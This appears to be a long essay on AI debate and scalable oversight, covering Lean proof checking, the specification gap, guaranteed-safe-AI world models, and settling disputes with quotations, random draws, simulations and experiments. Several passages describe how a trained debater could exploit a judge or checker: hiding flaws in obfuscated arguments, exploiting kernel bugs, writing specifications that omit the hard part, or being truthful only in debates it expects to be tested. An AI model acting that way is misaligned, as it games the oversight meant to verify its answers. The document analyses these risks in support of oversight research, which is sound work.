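Irving and colleagues describe a debate well suited to a proof-checking program. Alice and Bob disagree about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so the debaters continue until they disagree about a single inference. Here it is a step about left adjoints, which the judge can follow without knowing what a left adjoint is. If Alice loses there, she can't move on to another lemma, because by calling this one the first mistake she accepted everything before it.

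Irving and colleagues expected this story to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw. Their own example comes close to containing one. "Left adjoints are unique" is mathematicians' shorthand. A functor can have many left adjoints, but they all have the same structure and differ only in how their parts are labeled. Suppose Alice, who denies that the free functor is unique, produces two free functors with different labels. Taken literally, she is right. A mathematician would see that the difference doesn't matter, but the judge sees two things where Bob said there was one, and may well decide for Alice. With a proof checker, Bob would have had to write out the longer, correct statement before he could prove it.

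Long debates are another worry, because a judge might understand any three neighbouring statements in a debate of 100 and still lose track of the whole. In theory such a judge is good enough, but Irving and colleagues suspected that people working this way would make more mistakes. A proof checker also works through an argument one small piece at a time, but it keeps track of every step.

### What a proof checker does

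Users give Lean, a widely used proof checker, a statement in an unambiguous formal language and a proof of that statement. A small program called the kernel checks each inference in the proof against a fixed list of permitted ones. It accepts the proof if every inference is on the list and rejects it otherwise.

People and AI systems rarely write out every inference by hand. They use tactics, programs that fill in routine stretches of a proof. In an older example from OpenAI, a model had to prove a claim about a function *f* and a straight line. It restated the claim so that it only had to find one number *x* at which *f*(*x*) differs from *ax* + *b*, then proposed *x* = 0 and left the arithmetic to a tactic. A bug in a tactic does not compromise the result, because the tactic has to produce a full chain of inferences, which the kernel checks like any other.

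Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a formal proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that readers trust Lean's kernel instead, though a person still has to read the formal statement. They also have to accept the axioms from which the proof starts. An author can write "sorry" in place of a step, and Lean will provisionally accept the rest of the proof, so a reader should check that no "sorry" remains.

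Formal proof is very attractive to a laboratory that doubts its judges. A proof checker examines every step of an obfuscated argument, so it can find flaws that neither debater can locate. The laboratory also doesn't need a second debater. Jargon, anchoring, extra length and the popularity of the conclusion have no effect on the checker.

With human judges, a debater that tries more lines of argument during training is more likely to find one that fools them. Formal proof also avoids this problem if the axioms are consistent and the kernel has no bugs. A false theorem then has no valid proof, so a million attempts are no more likely to earn a reward than one. If the kernel does have a bug, training would reward a system for exploiting it. The laboratory can reduce that risk by checking each proof with a second kernel that other people wrote independently.

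### Results with and without a formal proof

In February 2026, OpenAI posted attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. The attempts were written in ordinary mathematical prose rather than as formal proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that it is hard to establish whether such attempts are correct without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five of the attempts were probably right after hearing from experts. It had been confident about another one that turned out to be wrong.

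In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems, this time with a Lean proof of each. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Mathematicians still objected, but mostly about credit, which a proof checker cannot settle. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Fournier-Facio complained that OpenAI's publicity for a result on infinite groups made it sound as if people had reached a stalemate, when two recent papers had already made progress.

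On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in 372 families, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

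Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two more depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen others. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but a proof assistant's kernel would have rejected any proof that relied on it.

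Mathematicians also distinguished between results with and without a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but worries about the more than half without a Lean proof. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Alex Townsend of Cornell says that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. The same article reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

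A mathematician who receives a checked result has to read the statement and decide whether it is new and worth having. If the result is unchecked, they also have to follow the proof, which can be hard. One mathematician quoted by Infobae called some of the manuscripts AI slop, and another said a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

Formal checking need not add much time. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17, about a fifth more, to formalise and verify it. Formalisation is presumably not always so easy, since OpenAI published the other 58% without doing it first.

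The Navier–Stokes proof also shows how narrow the guarantee is. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, compared the Lean proof with the accompanying paper and found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but a human referee still needs to check the paper, which people read to learn why the theorem is true.

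### How far a tennis ball flies

A question about physics needs some work before there is anything to prove. Suppose someone asks the laboratory's system how far a tennis ball will travel if it leaves the ground at 20 metres per second, at an angle of 45 degrees. A formal answer takes four steps:

1. Choose a model. Treat the ball as a point that moves sideways at a steady speed while gravity pulls it down.
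2. State the assumptions. The ground is level, gravity has the same strength *g* throughout the flight, and the air has no effect. If the ball leaves at speed *v* and angle *θ*, then after a time *t* it is *v* cos *θ* · *t* away and *v* sin *θ* · *t* − *gt*²/2 high.
3. Write the theorem in Lean's language.
4. Supply a proof and run the kernel.

The theorem might look like this:

```
theorem range (v g θ t : ℝ) (hg : 0 < g) (ht : 0 < t)
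    (landed : v * Real.sin θ * t - g * t^2 / 2 = 0) :
    v * Real.cos θ * t = v^2 * Real.sin (2 * θ) / g
```

The first line introduces four numbers and assumes that *g* and *t* are positive. The second assumes that the ball is at ground level at time *t*. The last line is the claim that the distance is then *v*² sin 2*θ* / *g*.

The proof divides the second line by *t*, which is not zero, to get *t* = 2*v* sin *θ* / *g*. Substituting this into the distance gives 2*v*² sin *θ* cos *θ* / *g*, which equals *v*² sin 2*θ* / *g* because 2 sin *θ* cos *θ* = sin 2*θ*. With *g* at 9.8 metres per second squared, the ball lands 400 / 9.8, or about 41 metres, away.

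A real tennis ball would not go nearly that far. If the air slows it by 0.02*v*² metres per second squared, which is about right for its size and weight, calculating the flight in small time steps gives a distance of about 26 metres. The theorem is still true and its proof has no gaps. Lean can't detect the problem because the theorem doesn't mention a tennis ball or air.

### The specification gap

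A specification is the formal statement meant to capture the real question. People still have to judge whether it does, and leaving out the air is only one way it can fail.

Lean measures angles in radians. If someone enters 45, meaning degrees, the formula gives about 36 metres. That result looks reasonable, and the theorem holds for 45 radians too.

Assumptions can also contradict one another. Someone who counts upward as positive might add the assumption that *g* is −9.8 and forget that the theorem already takes *g* to be positive. No number satisfies both. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would accept a proof that the ball travels a million kilometres. The laboratory can guard against this by also asking for a set of numbers that satisfies all the assumptions.

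These mistakes are unintentional. If the AI writes the specification as well as the proof, training gives it an incentive to make worse ones, because a statement that omits the difficult part of the question is easier to prove. Lean would then accept many proofs while the answers got no better. The laboratory would have the same problem it had with its lay judges, except that the mistakes would now be in the specifications.

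Physics poses a further difficulty. In mathematics a definition settles what a thing is, but *Lean4Physics* (2025), a project on college-level physics in Lean, points out that physics rests mainly on rules drawn from experiments. The project therefore began with units. Its library, PhysLib, defines how to calculate with physical quantities and take their derivatives, and it includes theorems useful in proofs. It also defines a conversion between physical quantities and plain numbers, with a proof that the conversion preserves their mathematical properties. A proof about metres can then use theorems already proved about numbers.

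Units should help with some specification errors, such as adding a distance to a time. They wouldn't help with the angle, since degrees and radians are both pure numbers, or supply the missing air. A library that starts with units and textbook theorems would also need much more to cover the oxygen molecule. Chemists explain its triplet state with an approximate picture, in which the last two electrons sit in separate orbitals with their spins aligned. Turning this into a theorem would require a proof that the errors in the approximation are too small to change the answer. The lay judge would still have to trust that the equations in the specification describe electrons.

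Physicists often rely on a theory long before anyone can prove it makes mathematical sense. In October 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof because they "would like to be convinced that it is correct." Many physicists aren't very concerned about the outcome, since the theory's predictions already match the data. A laboratory that accepted only formal proofs could not have used the theory until now.

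### Guarantees about actions

Some researchers want to apply formal proof to what an AI system does as well as to what it says. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues argue that safety standards for AI systems should be at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, because AI failures may soon be at least as dangerous. Above some level of risk or capability, they would require developers to show that a system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence.

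The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system stays within the specification, as long as the world behaves like the model.

In the ore mill example, the world model would describe how a heavy steel ball moves once it leaves the chute, and the specification would be that no ball crosses the walkway. If the person who writes the model wrongly believes that balls keep curving, the barrier stops every ball in the model and the proof succeeds. The verifier then certifies a design that could kill someone, because the real barrier is in the wrong place.

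The world model is still an improvement on the lay judges in one respect, because it contains their belief as a line of mathematics that a physicist would probably find after an hour with the model. The judges' belief affected thousands of verdicts without anyone having to write it down.

The main objection to the programme is that nobody can write a good enough world model for most of what AI systems will do. Even at the mill, the model would have to allow for a worn gate, a ball that bounces off a bolt, and a worker who moves the barrier to sweep the floor. If the system gives advice, the model also has to cover the people who read it, and no one has equations for how people behave.

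One reply is that a model can be wrong in many ways without making the guarantee wrong, if its errors are on the safe side. Suppose the question about the tennis ball is how far away bystanders should stand. In still air, drag only shortens the flight, so a proof that the ball lands within 41 metres is correct even though the model ignores air and gets the actual distance wrong. But a tailwind or a lot of backspin could carry the ball farther, so someone has to think of these and include them in the model.

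Dalrymple and colleagues argue that research could plausibly make such guarantees feasible in systems that remain competitive with those without them. That seems most likely for machinery, where engineers know roughly what can go wrong and in which direction the error goes. For a system whose effects depend on what people believe and do, it is hard to say which direction of error would be safer.

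### Debating the specification

A proof checker handles deduction far better than a person does, but it can't tell whether an assumption is true. So a laboratory could give each part of the job to whichever does it better, with debate for the specification and a checker for everything that follows from it:

1. Alice gives her answer in plain words, with a list of assumptions, a formal theorem and a proof.
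2. The checker runs the proof. If the proof fails, Alice loses, and the judge never has to read it.
3. If it passes, Bob may object that an assumption is false, that Alice has left something out, or that her theorem doesn't answer the question.
4. Bob may use the checker too, to prove that Alice's assumptions lead to some further conclusion.
5. The judge decides whether his objection is good.

Formal checking would make obfuscated arguments much less effective. Say Alice's case has 1,000 steps, of which 12 are assumptions about the world and one of those is false. The checker verifies the other 988. If Bob knows only that her answer is wrong and picks one of the remaining steps at random, he has a one in 12 chance of finding the false one, instead of one in 1,000. The judge could also reasonably look at all 12. Alice can still hide a false assumption inside a definition, for instance by defining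 "escaping ball" to exclude balls that get past a broken gate, but Bob can unpack her definitions and show the judge what they contain.

Bob's use of the checker could help a lay judge a good deal. The theorem about the tennis ball doesn't include the ball's weight, so Bob can prove from Alice's own assumptions that a party balloon launched at the same speed and angle also lands 41 metres away. Alice can't deny that this follows, because the checker has accepted the proof. Anyone who has thrown a balloon knows the conclusion is false, so even a judge who has never heard of drag can see that something is missing from Alice's model.

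A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a good model. If the question is about a heavy steel ball at the same speed, the air makes little difference and 41 metres is close to the truth, yet Bob can still derive the absurd result about the balloon. Alice then has to make another informal judgment, that her question was about steel and the effect is small enough to ignore. She would do better to add the air to her model and prove that it shortens the flight by no more than a stated amount. This turns most of the judgment back into deduction, leaving only the strength of the drag to be measured.

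The design also requires Alice to have a formal proof. A physicist who knows the answer from long experience but can't derive it loses at step 2. This would happen often, because so little of physics has been formalized in Lean.

The design also doesn't correct misconceptions, although it can make them harder to defend. Suppose Alice's list includes the assumption that anything leaving a curved path keeps curving. This applies to water as well as to balls, so Bob can prove from it that water curves as it comes out of a coiled hose, which most judges know is false. Alice can avoid this conclusion by restricting the assumption to solid objects, as some of the students in the spiral-tube experiment did. The exception is then written down where everyone can see it, but neither Bob nor the checker can prove it wrong by logic, because that requires a physical test such as rolling a ball out of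 a curved tube.

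## Documents, measurements and experiments as the deciding evidence

Some versions of debate try to end every dispute with something the judge can look up, calculate or observe. For example, a judge who thinks a ball keeps curving after it leaves a curved tube can roll one through and watch. The judge's opinion then matters less, though it rarely stops mattering altogether.

### Looking up a definition

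In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Irving explained how a document could settle the debate about whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If a dishonest debater defined NP as the problems that fast randomised computers can solve, the opponent could point to the definition on Wikipedia, and the debate would end once the judge read it.

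A liar in a debate has to begin with the truth and leave it later. If Alice claims that quantum computers can solve everything in NP, Bob can ask her for an algorithm that does it. She will probably lose if she can't name one. If she invents one, Bob can look for the flaw and narrow the dispute to some simple algebra, which the judge can do by hand or give to a program such as Mathematica. The judge has to follow each step from the original question to the algebra, but doesn't need to understand quantum computing.

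The algebra shows that one algorithm fails, but the original question is still open because another might work, and nobody has proved that quantum computers can't solve everything in NP. A judge who decides against Alice because she has no algorithm is assuming that a strong debater would have found one if it existed. Irving described the same weakness with black swans. Suppose the world contains exactly one black swan, and Alice says there are none. Anyone could check the swan if Bob pointed to it, but if he can't find it, Alice wins with a false claim.

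### Drawing one person at random

Some questions are easy to answer but slow to settle by debate. If Alice and Bob disagree about the average height of everyone in the world, they can keep halving the population and arguing about the average of one half, which takes about 33 halvings for eight billion people. Irving thought it would be embarrassing if a method meant to make advanced AI safe couldn't answer a simple statistical question quickly.

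His solution takes about two steps. Alice claims that the average is 1.6 metres, someone picks a person at random, and Alice receives a penalty equal to the square of the difference between her claim and that person's height.

Call her claim *c*, the height of the person *X*, and the true average *μ*. The difference *X* − *c* is the sum of *X* − *μ* and *μ* − *c*, so

(*X* − *c*)² = (*X* − *μ*)² + 2(*X* − *μ*)(*μ* − *c*) + (*μ* − *c*)²

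Over many draws, the middle term averages to zero, because people above and below the average cancel out. The first term averages to the variance, *σ*², which measures how much heights differ from person to person. This leaves

average penalty = *σ*² + (*c* − *μ*)²

Alice can't change the variance, so her best claim is the true average. If the average is 160 centimetres and the standard deviation is 10, she loses an average of 100 points by claiming 160, 125 by claiming 165, and 200 by claiming 170.

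A single draw is weak evidence. If Alice says 160 centimetres and Bob says 165, Bob comes closer whenever the person is taller than 162.5, which happens about 40% of the time if heights follow a bell curve. Over 100 people, Bob's total penalty is lower than Alice's less than 1% of the time. Training can use single draws because luck evens out over many games, but someone who needs the answer to this one question should draw more people.

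The judge's beliefs about height don't affect the penalty, but somebody has to decide whether children count and which list of people to draw from. If Bob supplies a list of basketball players, the best claim is the average height of basketball players. Alice and Bob could pick the person by adding two secret random numbers, as in the 2023 debate rules, so that neither could control who is drawn, but this wouldn't fix a bad list.

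Alice's best claim also depends on the form of the penalty. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, her best claim would be the median instead of the mean. The two are close for height, but suppose nine people earn $20,000 and a tenth earns $820,000. Her best claim is then $100,000 under the squared penalty and $20,000 under the absolute one, so the judge has to know whether the question is about the mean or the median.

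The squared penalty also works for probabilities. Rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, so when Alice says there is a 70% chance of rain, her penalty is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters call the average of these penalties the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### Quotations

Irving explained to Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that the facts everybody knows are too few to end most debates. Quotations from documents provide many more.

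*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system for this built at DeepMind. GopherCite sent each question to Google Search, read the pages it found, and answered with a supporting quotation. The software allowed it to quote only words that appeared on the page. Human raters then decided whether the answer was a plausible reply, and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

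GopherCite's answers passed both tests 80% of the time on factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that asked for an explanation. When it declined to answer the one-third of questions it was least sure about, the rates for the questions it did answer rose to 90% and 80%. Out of 100 factual questions, declining would reduce the bad answers from 20 to about 7, but also the good answers from 80 to about 60.

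An answer can pass both tests and still be false. GopherCite used pages without checking whether they were trustworthy, and it sometimes chose misleading passages even from authoritative sources. Irving thought well-supported false answers were rare but had no figure for how often they occurred. Filan worried that the training rewarded the model for finding whatever evidence sounded best, since the model wrote its answer first and chose the quotation afterwards. Irving replied that one quotation was never supposed to be enough, and he planned for an opponent to respond with other quotations.

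Suppose Alice and Bob are debating physics before a judge who wrongly expects a ball to keep curving after it leaves a tube. Alice quotes a textbook as saying "the ball continues to curve after it leaves the tube." Those words are in the book, but Bob quotes the beginning of the sentence, "Many students wrongly believe that". The judge can then see that the book doesn't support Alice, even if he still expects the ball to curve.

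Alice does better with a medieval treatise on impetus, because the whole treatise supports her position. Bob then has to persuade the judge that modern textbooks are more reliable, and that "impetus" is not just an old word for momentum. Judges who share the medieval belief may find the treatise sensible. If someone has planted a false document, both debaters may quote it in good faith.

Answering a question about one document may require other documents. Irving had worked on summaries because he thought judges could check them against the article alone, but he found that a good summary often uses outside knowledge, for example to explain jargon or convert a price into another currency. Experiments in which one hidden text contains everything relevant therefore omit the need for outside knowledge.

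### Debate with sources

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debaters with access to reference sources on judges with strong opinions. The study used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and half were sceptics. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. The study compared debate with standard consultancy, and the AIs cited the reference sources in both formats.

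| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate's advantage was statistically significant overall and for the mainstream judges, but for the sceptics it could be due to chance.

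Citations did little to protect judges from a single misleading adviser. In 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% of the judges kept the right answer. Debate and consultancy both had sources, so the opponent in debate probably accounts for most of the difference between their results. An opponent can bring up what the other side leaves out. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

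Judges who were confident in a wrong answer were hard to correct, even with sources. Among judges who started out wrong, debate changed the minds of 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. Consultancy did slightly better with the high-confidence group, changing the minds of 42%, though that difference could be due to chance.

The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% would have scored 0.25, so their confidence was only slightly more informative than that after debate, and worse after consultancy.

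The researchers chose claims that people could verify with reliable sources, and they gave the debaters relevant sources. A laboratory's debaters would have to find their own, and would have a reason to pick those that suited their side. Judges can't easily do this research alone either. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, online research didn't make people more accurate than GPT-4 itself.

### Simulations

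A simulation can produce evidence that no document contains. Alice and Bob might disagree about how high a weight on a frictionless spring will bounce, and agree to settle the question by simulation. The judge only has to read the result, but somebody has to choose the rule the simulation uses.

Suppose Alice divides each bounce into 63 short steps. At each step, her program moves the weight according to its current speed and changes the speed according to the current pull of the spring. This method is standard and sounds reasonable, but each step slightly overshoots. After one full bounce, the weight swings about 37% farther than when it started, which a real weight on such a spring would never do.

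The halving game wouldn't catch this error, because every step in Alice's simulation follows the agreed rule. Bob can expose it by running the same program with steps a tenth as long. The weight then swings only about 3% farther. Without knowing anything about springs, the judge can see that the answer depends on the step size, which it shouldn't.

That test catches only errors caused by the steps. If the program leaves out the air, or assumes that balls keep curving, shorter steps will give the same wrong answer more precisely. Before trusting the program on a new throw, the judge could ask it to predict cases with known results, such as ten real throws of a tennis ball. The judge would then have to decide whether the new throw is enough like those ten, because a program that predicts tennis balls well on calm days may do badly in a storm.

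### Experiments and outcomes

An experiment avoids the question of whether the program matches the world. Alice and Bob can each mark where they think the ball will cross the edge of the table. The laboratory can then roll it and penalise each of them by the squared distance between their mark and the actual crossing point, which no argument about impetus can change.

After an experiment, the losing debater can still make excuses, such as that the table sloped or the ball was spinning. It helps if both debaters agree on the setup and write down their predictions in advance. The judge can then ignore most explanations offered afterwards, but still has to decide whether the experiment resembles the case in question.

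Evidence is harder to interpret when nobody can see the thing under debate, such as the spins in an oxygen molecule. Liquid oxygen clings between the poles of a strong magnet, while liquid nitrogen pours through. Physicists expect oxygen to cling if it is a triplet, because its two aligned spins then act together like a tiny magnet. A lay judge can watch the oxygen stick without knowing what this has to do with spin. If the debater arguing for "singlet" predicted that the oxygen would pour through, the judge has a good reason to favour "triplet". If both debaters predicted that it would stick, the result doesn't favour either answer, and the judge still has to weigh their explanations.

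Experiments are too slow and expensive for every training game, but the laboratory may not need that many. Suppose again that 70% of judges side with the curving ball, so that a debater who says "straight" against one who says "curve" averages −0.4 points. If the laboratory settles a share *p* of these debates by rolling a ball, the debater who says "straight" wins all of those and averages

*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*)

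This is positive when *p* is more than about 29%. Alternatively, the laboratory could test only 1% of the debates and give each tested debate 40 times the weight. The average is then 0.4 − 0.396, just above zero. However, rewards this uneven would make training less stable.

The debaters must not be able to predict which debates the laboratory will test, or they could learn to tell the truth only in those. Picking debates at random may also reveal misconceptions that nobody at the laboratory knew about, which screening judges for known mistakes can't do. But the laboratory can pick only from questions it is able to test, and debaters may learn to recognize those questions.

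The laboratory can get some results just by waiting. It can score a weather forecast the next day, but it can't wait long enough to score a forecast for the next century. At the mill, if the laboratory only waited, it would discover a faulty barrier only when a ball escaped.

### Knowledge that comes from patterns

In the 2019 interview, Irving also mentioned a harder case, in which a debater says it will rain tomorrow because it has looked at all the past weather and it feels like rain. Tomorrow's weather will show whether the debater was right, but the judge may have to decide today.

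Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. One debater says a problem is easier to solve by looking at energy, and the other prefers to look at forces. Each is relying on having worked through many problems and found that one approach usually did better, not on a logical argument. In principle, they could debate how well each approach did on the first half of those problems, then on a quarter, and so on. But a trained AI system won't remember how every example went, just as a physicist doesn't remember every homework problem.

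Learning the prior, also called imitative generalisation, is an idea of Christiano's for making this kind of knowledge checkable. Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains it with photographs of dogs. People who don't know the breeds have to label some new photographs, and they have a large set with the right labels to learn from. In that set every husky stands on snow, but some of the new huskies stand on grass. An ordinary model may learn that a husky is a picture with a lot of white at the bottom. The proposed method goes like this:

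1. A computer searches for a guidebook, *z*, that tells people how to label the photographs.
2. People judge how plausible the guidebook is before seeing any data.
3. They use it to label the old photographs, and the computer records how much probability they give to the right labels.
4. The computer keeps the guidebook with the highest combined score.
5. People use that guidebook to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest.

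If *x* is a photograph and *y* is its label, the score is

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The first term is how plausible the guidebook is, and the second adds up how well people predict the labels with it. In practice, models would imitate most of these human judgments too. "Huskies are fluffy and look like wolves" and "huskies are pictures with snow" fit the old photographs equally well, but people find the first far more plausible, so it scores higher.

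In the physics laboratory, the guidebook would record what the system had learned from data, including when to use energy and when to use forces. The judge could then end a debate by looking up the relevant passage, without the debaters going back over all the data.

This method could also overrule a misconception. Suppose people think "balls keep curving" is 1,000 times as plausible as "balls go straight". If each recorded path is three times as likely under "balls go straight", seven balls are enough to make that rule the more plausible one, since 3⁷ is 2,187. People have to work out honestly what each rule predicts, even if they don't believe it. When there is little data, their initial beliefs still determine which rule they favour.

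The same arithmetic can work against good judgment. Suppose people find the wolf-like description 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, but the description gives the right label a 95% probability and the snow rule gives it 99%. After 170 photographs of huskies, the data favor the snow rule by a factor of (0.99 / 0.95)¹⁷⁰, or about 1,100, which outweighs its lower initial plausibility. People's sense of plausibility therefore protects them from a bad rule only if that rule doesn't fit the data much better than the good one.

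Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A guidebook with everything a large model knows would be far too long to read, though debate might help people find the parts that matter. Searching through possible guidebooks is hard, and some knowledge may not fit into words. For example, nobody knows how to write instructions that would let a person predict how proteins fold. One alternative is a neural network with labels on its parts, such as "this part detects dog ears", but then people have to know whether the labels are right. A guidebook could also just tell people to copy a large neural network's answers, which would predict the data very well without explaining anything.

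Irving described another obstacle in *learning the smooth prior*. It is hard to say how plausible several similar statements are together. Suppose a guidebook makes the same claim in ten slightly different ways, and people find each version 90% plausible. Multiplying the ten figures gives 35%, but if the versions mean the same thing, the right answer is still about 90%. Irving also suspected that the best version of the method might be debate with cross-examination, although he was less sure after writing out the argument.

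### Questions that no source can settle

Barnes accepts that a laboratory can also train a system on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, as long as an experiment can reveal them. She doubts this would cover everything a model might learn. Some experiments are too dangerous to run, and some past events left no records. For other questions, such as whether quantum computers can solve everything in NP, the best source may be a survey of expert opinion.

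A source can also settle the facts without settling which answer is better. Filan was born in Australia and is an Australian citizen, but he was living in the United States at the time of his interview with Barnes. If someone asks whether he is Australian because they want to know where he lives, a plain "yes" is accurate but unhelpful. His passport can't show which answer the person needs. Barnes thought that debates about which answer is better would often turn to ethics, because the debaters would argue about the consequences of the judge's choice.

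A laboratory can sometimes observe whether a judge is going wrong even when nobody can look up the right answer. In the 2019 interview, Irving described an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except that one had a white-sounding name and the other a black-sounding name. Employers called back the applicants with white-sounding names more often. No document records how good a candidate is, but the name shouldn't make a difference. A laboratory could run the same debate twice with only the name changed and see whether the verdict changes. This test would not detect a judge who undervalues both candidates equally.
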